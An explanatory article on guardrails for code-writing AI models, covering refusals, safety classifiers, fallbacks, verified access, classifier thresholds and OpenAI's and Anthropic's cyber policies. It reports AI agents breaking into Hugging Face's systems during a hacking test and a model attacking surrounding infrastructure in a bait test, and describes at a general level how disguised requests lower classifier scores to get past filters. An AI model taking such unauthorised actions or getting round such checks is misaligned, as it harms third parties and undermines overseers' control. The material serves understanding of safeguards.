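# Guardrails on code-writing AI models, and what happens when users switch to another model or tool

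## What guardrails on code-writing models are

A code-writing model is a large language model that can write, explain and repair computer programs. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. A guardrail here means any measure a developer uses to stop a deployed model from helping with harmful code. Harmful code includes password stealers and other malicious software, as well as tools for breaking into systems without the owner's consent.

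Early coding assistants mostly finished the line a programmer had started. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) contrasts them with models that work alone for hours or even days. These models read a whole project, run programs, look at what went wrong and try again, so their guardrails have to deal with much more than the few lines of text that a guardrail on an autocomplete tool checks.

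### How people reach a model

Most people use these models through a chat application such as ChatGPT, where they type a request and copy the code from the reply. Programmers often use an API (application programming interface) instead, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive the answers. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, gives the model a task along with the means to open files, run commands and act on the results. OpenAI offers its current general models in all three ways, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Cloud resellers, such as Amazon with its Bedrock service, sell access to models that other companies developed. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

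The routes differ in how much the developer can see and correct once the model is out.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the developer can watch | What the developer can change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | The developer | Requests, answers and the user's account | The model, the filters around it and the user's access |
| API | The developer | Requests and answers, though often under the account of a company that built a product on the API | The same |
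| Coding agent | Usually the developer; the commands may run on the user's own machine | The task, plus whatever files and command results the agent sends to the model | The same, and the agent software through updates |
| Cloud reseller | Usually the reseller | Whatever the two companies have agreed | New versions and filters, within the same agreement |
| Downloaded weights | The user | Nothing | Nothing in copies that people already hold |

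The most important factor is whose computers run the model. A developer that runs the model itself can replace it overnight, tighten a filter or close an account without the user installing anything. With a reseller, there is a second company between the developer and the user. Some of the most sensitive models are now offered through resellers. ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026) reproduces a post of 2 December in which OpenAI promised eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber, a model for security work, through Bedrock as well as through its own API and Codex.

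When users download a model's weights, they also get any refusal behavior the developer trained into the model. A filter that runs as a separate program applies only if they choose to run it too. A developer that discovers a weakness in the guardrails can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded.

### Three things that "code safety" can mean

"Code safety" covers at least three concerns: whether a model refuses to write harmful code, whether the code it writes is free of security flaws, and whether it stays within what the user has permitted when it works as an agent. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Guardrails against harmful code concern only refusal.

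*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether models will write malicious code. It distinguishes refusal evaluation from vulnerability evaluation. Refusal evaluation tests whether a model declines a request for malicious code that would actually run, such as a program that secretly records everything typed on a colleague's computer. Vulnerability evaluation tests whether the code a model writes for an innocent request contains bugs that an attacker could exploit, such as a flaw in a small web shop's login page that would let a stranger read the customer list.

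The threat differs too. Refusal tests are about deliberate misuse by the user, while vulnerability tests are about an honest user who ends up with insecure code. A model could refuse every request for spyware and still write insecure login pages, so a good score on one kind of test is no evidence about the other. Researchers routinely confuse the two. Young and Moody found that a substantial fraction of benchmarks presented as "code security" tests measure whether models avoid flaws when responding to innocent requests, and they left several out of their review for that reason. Whenever they disagreed about a candidate after reading it in full, they disagreed about which kind of test it was. A "code security" score in a product announcement could come from either kind, so it is worth checking which.

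Keeping an agent within its permissions is a separate problem because an agent can exceed them without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, treats malicious actors and unauthorised actions by the model as two distinct pathways to harm. OpenAI had a recent example of the second. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then built a test containing bait to see whether a model stuck on a very hard task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model, without the safeguards of the public product, took the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure whether Astra will write a password stealer for someone who asks for one.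 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, tests resistance to manipulation by users and obedience to restrictions in separate chapters.

A programmer whose agent halts halfway through a job may not know whether it was stopped over suspected cyber misuse or suspected unauthorised behaviour by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for either one, and that both mistakes could slow or stop a task.

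### The basic terms

In a *refusal*, the model itself declines a request because its developer trained it to. For example, a user asks for a program that copies the saved passwords from another person's browser, and the model declines to write it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for programmers, uses credential theft as its example of a clearly malicious request.

Whether a model refuses depends on the form of the request as well as its subject. A user can ask a model to explain how a keylogger (a program that records keystrokes) works, or to write one. Young and Moody report that thirteen models that specialise in code refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations, but refused the matching requests for code less often, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. This is the opposite of what one would expect. The finding comes from their own unpublished benchmark,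 so someone else needs to confirm it. If it holds, a refusal rate that combines the two kinds of request will make a coding model look safer than it is.

A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For example, it might block a request to probe a company's network for ways in, even if the coding model would have started the task. Developers can also use a *fallback*, sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of blocking them. OpenAI set up its system to send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to the older GPT-5.2.

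Most security knowledge is *dual use*, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers, which makes it hard for classifiers and refusals to stop only the attackers. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. A *false positive* is a legitimate request that a guardrail blocks or downgrades. For example, the owner of a web shop might ask the model to look for security holes in her own payment page, and the classifier might mistake her for an attacker. Developers try to reduce such mistakes with *verified access*, which means looser guardrails for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Daybreak programme now has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attack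 exercises.

A *bypass*, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its guardrails should have blocked. For example, a model that refused to write a password stealer might write it when the same user disguises the request. The developer may then *patch* the bypass by changing the model or a classifier so that the method no longer works. *Switching* means taking the request to another model, tool, platform or account, which doesn't require clever prompting.

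A user can take a refused request to an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. The model may still refuse to write the password stealer, but the developer can't screen the request with a classifier or close the user's account, and a person with the right skills can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. These researchers want looser limits, and no count of such attackers accompanies their claim.

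*Uplift* is what a model lets a user do beyond what they could already do with other tools and information. If a working attack program for an old flaw is already on a public website, a model that writes another one provides almost no uplift. A model provides a great deal if it finds an unknown flaw and writes the attack program for a user who could have done neither. The other tools include other models, so the uplift from any one model shrinks when a comparable model with weaker guardrails becomes available.

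### Why the matter grew in 2026

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, first published in December 2023, that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That rating is the reason for the trained refusals and the fallback described above. Later models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the top level, "Critical", for the model it was preparing, and on 1 September it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. It released the model publicly two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

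A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. For Astra, OpenAI pointed to a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched it assemble a full attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the host computer.

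These ratings describe what a model can do, but ordinary customers will get less from it because guardrails restrict its use. OpenAI notes, for example, that its published test results for Astra reflect the looser Daybreak Blue access, not the default product.

By the end of the year, a Critical rating was no longer unusual. On 5 November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, rated Critical for cybersecurity, to selected customers of Daybreak Red. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both Critical, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The December post about GPT-6.2 Cyber does not give a rating.

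Sol is the important case because OpenAI sells it as the model for everyday work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Sol costs a quarter as much as the new Astra through the API. In OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws, Sol took control in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 53.5% for the new Astra and 31.5% for the September Astra. Within eleven weeks, the top rating had passed from the September flagship to a cheap general-purpose model that scored higher on this test. OpenAI tightened the default limits on both new models.

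OpenAI assigns the levels itself, but outsiders have tested some of the same models. The security firm Irregular found that the new Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. No model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, adds that Irregular's results show no improvement over the September model.

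The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planted no route into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result is less impressive than it sounds because a configuration error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI also cautions that a real attacker would first have to get in and then avoid or outpace the defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* points out that AISI tested versions without the guardrails of the public products. The result therefore shows what those guardrails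 have to hold back, but not how well they do so.

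## Which coding requests are restricted

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester working for a hospital may need a program that turns an ordinary staff login into full control of a server. A criminal who has stolen such a login needs the same program and may ask for it in the same words. The tester's work is lawful because she has a contract with the hospital, but the model can't check that contract, and the criminal can claim to have one too.

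A closer reading of the request therefore often can't solve the problem of dual use. OpenAI gives an example in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, a post about access for security professionals. A user asked for working attack code for a publicly known flaw in a popular set of website-building tools, without giving a reason or mentioning permission. With default settings, GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or declined it and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a customer OpenAI had vetted, the same model built a small vulnerable server and the code to attack it.

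The user then asked to try the attack on a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the vetted customer. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small group of partners, wrote the program and tried it on the local test server. At each step, the answer to the same request depended on the customer's level of access.

Some requests reveal their purpose, such as one for a ransom note to go with a program that encrypts files. To judge the purpose of other requests, a developer needs information from outside the conversation. Before it widens access, OpenAI wants to be more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. Without that information, a developer has to choose which kinds of request to block for everyone, and will refuse some honest users as a result.

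### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories in a post about the safeguards on its 2026 model Claude Fable 5. It trains its safety classifiers to tell these categories apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; programs that wipe computers; sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
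| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in); security tests of payment networks | Block requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
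| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known flaws; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow requests; any block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited category includes things that defenders need. Anthropic acknowledges that security teams regularly practise hiding programs from antivirus software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and real attackers often use them. More generally, it reserves the category for help that offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Customers using other Claude models also could not unlock prohibited uses through a self-serve application, according to Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

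The high-risk category covers getting into a system, gaining more privileges and moving from one machine to the next, which make up much of a penetration tester's ordinary work. Anthropic accepts that these actions can be legitimate or harmful depending on who performs them and with whose authorisation. Fable 5 blocks them because the company can't yet distinguish legitimate from harmful use reliably enough.

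Anthropic still blocks many requests labeled low-risk. It doesn't regard them as highly concerning, but they fall within its safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it also deliberately blocks. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request for help listing a company's public web servers, for example, may be refused even though Anthropic thinks it is probably fine.

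Anthropic leaves several activities out of these categories, including game cheating, web scraping, solving captchas and stealing cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. An email that tricks someone into installing malware is a prohibited use, while one that only persuades the victim to send money is fraud, which the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover.

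These categories describe what Anthropic wants its classifiers to do. The post gives no figures for how often the classifiers sort requests correctly, and the company expects to revise the lists as it learns from real use.

### Flaws that other models can't find

Anthropic sorts requests to search for flaws into two of its categories. A request is low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw. If they couldn't easily find it, Anthropic calls the request "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and aims to block it.

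An owner has to know about a flaw to fix it. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers can sometimes work out an attack from a public report or from the fix itself. A refusal from Fable 5 may keep attackers from learning about a flaw that only it can find, but if many models can already find the flaw, refusing does little to stop attackers and may leave the owner without a fix.

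This means that Anthropic's limit should loosen as rival models improve. The company's draft scale for rating bypasses measures uplift against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have been serious because, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find it then. A bypass with the same effect today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

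The rule is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it. A shop owner who wants her payment page checked will send the same request whether the page contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a top expert would notice, so a classifier based only on her request can't distinguish the two cases.

Anthropic also describes the threshold in two ways that don't quite match. In one place the restriction covers flaws that other widely available models can't *easily* find, and in another the company worries about types of flaw that *no* other model can identify. A flaw that one rival could find with great effort would meet the first description but not the second. The company doesn't define "widely available" either, so it isn't clear whether a rival's model counts if only vetted customers can use it.

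The rule also hurts defenders, because it withholds help with the flaws that an owner is least likely to discover by other means. Anthropic accepts this drawback out of caution. It applies the comparison with rivals only to finding flaws, and Fable 5 blocks the automatic generation of exploits whatever other models can do.

### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI's written policy for security work is based on permission. Customers who want looser limits through its Daybreak programme must agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy, published on a help page that was current at the end of November 2026. The policy forbids using OpenAI's services to compromise an information system. It treats dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it. By this standard, the hospital's tester does nothing wrong as long as she attacks only the servers her contract covers.

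OpenAI's models can't inspect her contract either, so in practice the company also restricts types of request. Customers without special approval can use its models for secure code review, repairs and planning against possible threats. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. This is a program that shows an attacker could use a flaw.

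The two companies differ most clearly on searching for flaws. Anthropic considers whether other models could find the same flaw. OpenAI restricts large-scale searches by AI agents, and attacks that chain several exploits together, unless the user belongs to its trusted access programme. So a shop owner with one very subtle flaw in her payment page should get more help from OpenAI, while a student who sets agents to search a thousand projects for simple mistakes may get more help from Anthropic. These predictions are based on the published rules, as neither company has released a test comparing such cases.

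OpenAI also varies the rules among customers who have no special approval. It trained Astra with a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests that OpenAI's standard policy allows, and it applies a more cautious boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic's four categories don't distinguish between ordinary accounts in this way.

Approval can unlock help that looks plainly criminal out of context. In its post on GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed credential theft among the things that safeguards would block even for vetted defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) shows how OpenAI's models handled a request for a Mac program that would get around the system's password protections and decrypt a browser's cookies. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a program to take over accounts.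 GPT-5.6 Sol declined the request, even with the looser Daybreak Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through Daybreak Red, complied.

OpenAI reports the same pattern across a larger set of advanced requests, including requests to bypass logins and chain exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself. Daybreak Blue access removed the filters around Sol but raised completions only slightly, so almost all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training.

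### Three hard cases

Suppose the owner of a web shop learns from a scanner that her payment software has a known flaw. Before she takes the shop offline for repairs, she wants proof that someone could exploit the flaw. Testing her own shop harms nobody, but the test code would also work against every other shop with the same software.

Anthropic allows Fable 5 to repair a flaw but tells it to refuse to prove the flaw with an exploit, because it classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, still describes a similar split. All users of the company's generally available models can look for flaws in their own source code and patch known ones, but classifiers may interrupt them if they try to confirm that an exploit works.

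The owner would probably have no more success with OpenAI. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue, according to the system card. The 92% figure is now a poor guide to what Blue customers receive. By the end of November, OpenAI was applying standard safeguards to Astra for Blue customers unless their organisation also had approval for Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for.

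The shop owner has only one warning, so she could reasonably install the repair without proof that an attacker could use the flaw. The refusal leaves her a little less certain. A security team with hundreds of warnings has to decide which to deal with first, and OpenAI gives this as a reason why defenders need proof-of-concept exploits. If the model refuses to write them, the team could spend days on flaws that no attacker could use.

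A user might have a half-written program that collects documents from a computer and compresses them, and ask a coding agent to add the part that uploads them to a remote server. The result could be a backup tool or a way to steal files, depending on whether the person who runs it has a right to the documents. The unfinished code may not show whether they do.

Anthropic's ban on malware covers improving, modifying and debugging it as well as writing it from scratch, so it applies even if someone else wrote most of the program. Ordinary debugging is benign, so the category of a request depends on what the program is for. Anthropic has no separate category for programs whose purpose is unclear. Fable 5 may block requests involving such programs, because the safety margin in its classifiers means a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

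A coding agent has more context than a chatbot that sees a single pasted function. The rest of the project may include a settings page for the backup tool, or instructions for hiding the program from the computer's owner. OpenAI was already training for such situations in 2025. According to its *GPT-5 Codex System Card*, the company generated artificial requests, code fragments and working environments related to malware, then used them to teach its codex-1 model when to refuse and how to handle dual-use cases.

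Even a full view of one project may not be enough. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps from different sessions or accounts into something harmful. No rule about single requests can prevent this, which is one reason the company gives its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users.

The user could explain that the program is for backups. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that people with a permitted request narrow its scope, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they don't need. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. An honest explanation may help the system recognise a legitimate request, but a thief can give the same explanation.

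The last case is the difference between explaining malware and writing it. A student might ask how ransomware spreads between computers, which any security textbook covers. Anthropic treats education, high-level descriptions and widely known security practices as benign, but it prohibits writing the ransomware. Coding models didn't always follow this distinction in Young and Moody's tests.

Whether to restrict a request is less clear when a hospital's security analyst finds a suspicious file and needs to know exactly what it does. A detailed answer helps her remove the file from the hospital's computers, but it could also help someone else build a similar program because it explains how the parts work together.

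Anthropic lists this work, known as reverse engineering, as benign for Fable 5, but warns on its October help page that classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. OpenAI said vetted GPT-5.5 users would meet fewer refusals on tasks including malware analysis and reverse engineering, which implies that other users would meet more. Anthropic's stated policy is the more permissive of the two, but an analyst without special access could face interruptions or refusals from either company's models.

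### Restrictions with other aims

Fable 5's guardrails also cover attempts to copy the model's abilities. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), an article that quotes a company statement to Business Insider, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as subjects that the model's classifiers may flag. Distillation means training another model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of the same skills. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 either doesn't answer or passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

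This restriction differs from a ban on malware because the answers can be harmless. A competitor could use thousands of ordinary programming exercises to train its model, and a teacher could use the same exercises in a course. A single request is likely to reveal even less about the user's purpose than a request for an exploit would. The restriction protects Anthropic's commercial interests, but it could also matter for security, since a copied model might have the original's skills without its guardrails.

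A user's location can also affect their access. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict access to its cybersecurity programme in "high-risk jurisdictions" and by high-risk organisations, but its system card for Astra doesn't name them. When Anthropic decides whether to loosen its limits for an applicant, it considers the applicant's legal and regulatory environment. It also considers the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities to other uses or compel the applicant to provide access.

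Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For its highest level of access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government. Two penetration testers with equally valid contracts could therefore ask for the same program and get different answers because of where their firms operate or whom else they serve.

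## How the restrictions are enforced

Suppose the hospital's penetration tester asks a coding agent to write the program she needs, which turns an ordinary staff login into full control of a server. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, a safety classifier may block her request or the model's answer, and she gets either an error message or a reply from a less capable model. Even if she receives the program, the model's developer may later review her account and restrict or close it.

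Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". No measure is reliable enough alone, but someone who wants to misuse the model has to get past all of them. A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different requests from the first. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. The second filter adds nothing against a disguise that fools both. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that cover the same subject.

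Nearly all public information about how the layers work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside testers have attacked some layers, but the companies alone decide how to configure them and how much to disclose.

### The model's own refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three ways the company trained the model to respond. The model should answer low-risk dual-use requests in full and refuse operational help with harmful actions such as creating malware. For high-risk dual-use requests, it should "safe-complete", which means giving as much help as it can without the risky details. The tester might therefore get an explanation of how attackers gain control of a server and how to prevent it, but no working program.

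Because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words, OpenAI has since added simulated working environments to the training to teach its models to act safely. Some of these environments are based on records of real security-related use.

The model can use everything in its context, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. It usually can't see what the same person asked from another account. Refusing takes no extra computing power, because a refusal is just one of the answers the model can give. But refusals also deny help to some honest users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's cyber policy slightly less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier general model, but was more helpful with legitimate security work. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because the developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else has got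 worse.

Refusal training misses some disguised requests, and it can't give the model a way to verify the contract. OpenAI cites the need for context as a reason to add a separate monitoring system.

### Classifiers on the request and the answer

A classifier that reads requests can act before the model writes anything. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.3-Codex had two stages. A fast classifier checked only whether text was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower "safety reasoner" determined which category of OpenAI's cyber policy the text fell into and whether the user could safely see it.

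Using two stages saves money because the slower safety reasoner doesn't have to read all the content unrelated to cybersecurity. However, it never examines anything the fast classifier misses. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in its tests, so up to 10% could have passed without reaching the safety reasoner.

The system covered the user's requests, the model's answers, and its tool calls (the instructions an agent sends to other software). The tester might only ask the agent to "finish this script", and the script's purpose may not become clear until the model writes the missing part.

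OpenAI introduced *activation classifiers* with GPT-5.6 Sol. These classifiers read the numerical patterns inside the model while it generates an answer, not the text. If the patterns suggest harmful content is coming, the system holds back the answer until a separate check has examined it, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers with Astra, but must train and tune them separately for each model because the internal patterns differ.

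Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, and they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's October 2026 help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. For example, a programmer's request for help tidying up an old project could be blocked because a forgotten folder contains an attack script.

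Classifiers use computing power and can delay answers. Neither company says how much computing power its misuse classifiers use, but OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for a related system that watches Astra for unauthorised actions. Classifiers also flag some harmless use and miss some misuse, and the developer can partly choose which mistake happens more often.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

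A typical classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks any request that scores at or above it. The ten requests below and their scores are invented. The second column gives the user's real purpose, which the classifier can't observe.

| Request | Real purpose | Score | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
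| Fix a crash in a calendar app | Harmless | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explain what a firewall does | Harmless | 0.10 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look for security flaws in my login page | Harmless | 0.35 | Allowed | Blocked |
| List my company's public web servers | Harmless | 0.40 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Check whether my server has a known flaw | Harmless | 0.45 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Add an upload function to my backup program (sent by a thief) | Harmful | 0.50 | Allowed | Blocked |
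| Explain what this suspicious file does | Harmless | 0.55 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Turn a staff login into control of a server (sent by the tester) | Harmless | 0.75 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Turn a staff login into control of a server (sent by a criminal) | Harmful | 0.75 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write ransomware | Harmful | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier stops two of the three harmful requests and one of the seven harmless ones. At 0.30, it stops all three harmful ones but also five of the harmless ones. The tester and the criminal typed the same words and got the same score, so no threshold can stop one without stopping the other.

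Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.30 creates a safety margin. This blocks five more requests, four of them harmless, and the developer knows in advance that most will be harmless. Anthropic expected Fable 5's wide margin to frustrate users but accepted the extra blocks so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

The margin also provides some protection against bypasses. Suppose someone disguises the ransomware request well enough to reduce its score from 0.97 to 0.60. The request would get past a threshold of 0.70, but not one of 0.30. When the margin is wide, a disguise that lowers the score only slightly tends to work only for requests that were probably harmless anyway.

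Engineers describe this trade-off using *recall*, the share of harmful content that a classifier flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged content that is harmful. In the table, the lower threshold raises recall from 67% to 100% and cuts precision from 67% to 38%. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall for GPT-5.3-Codex. On a set of difficult examples, its safety reasoner had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision for user requests. For the model's answers, it had 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision, so about three in four flags on answers were wrong.

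OpenAI filled that test with borderline cases and bypasses that had worked on an earlier version, so the figures don't reflect ordinary traffic. OpenAI also counted a flag as correct if the content was high-risk dual use, whatever the user's purpose. A flag on the tester's program would count as correct, so the share of flagged users with bad intentions could be even lower than the precision figures suggest.

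Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the table. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. About 92% of the requests it flagged would be harmless.

A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by building a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example from another field. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for generating the classifier's training examples, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% and still generally caught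 dangerous and dual-use research.

In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new version of its cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported bypass, and the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By November, blocks had fallen. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic maintains that the guardrails are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm that, because a classifier that was simply more permissive would also block fewer requests. To check the claim, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests each version missed.

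### Block or fallback

Falling back to another model is better than blocking the request for users the classifier flags by mistake, because they still get an answer. Users with bad intentions also get an answer, and they lose only the help that the original model could give and the fallback model can't.

That difference can be small. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Rerouted users got GPT-5.2, which is related to GPT-5.2-Codex but not the same model, so these scores are only a rough guide to what they lost. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the High rating because it wasn't consistent enough across whole operations. If the same was true of GPT-5.2, rerouting hindered a long campaign more than a single attack on a website.

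OpenAI described its rerouting on the Cyber Safety help page for programmers. Anthropic's page on Fable 5 also covers Fable 5.1. The two companies' systems differ mainly in how long a fallback lasts and how much control the user has.

| | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic: Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of suspicious cyber activity | A classifier flags a request or something else the model reads |
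| Replacement model | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |
| Duration | Could affect a whole account; OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| Notice to the user | The model's name in API logs and a message in the command-line tool, with other products to follow | A notice in the conversation and a label on the answer |
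| What the user can do | Join the trusted access scheme to regain the stronger model | Switch back, or turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation |

Anthropic's API customers don't get an automatic fallback. Until they set one up themselves, their software receives a notice that the model stopped, with no substitute answer.

Anthropic has kept this design for its newest models, and Fable 5.2 still passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The company has also extended fallbacks to models below Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass requests for exploits or penetration testing to Opus 4.8, but can still scan source code for flaws. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block some other requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract their internal reasoning.

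Opus 4.8 has its own guardrails, which could stop the tester again after she switches. Her remaining option with Anthropic would be to apply for verified access.

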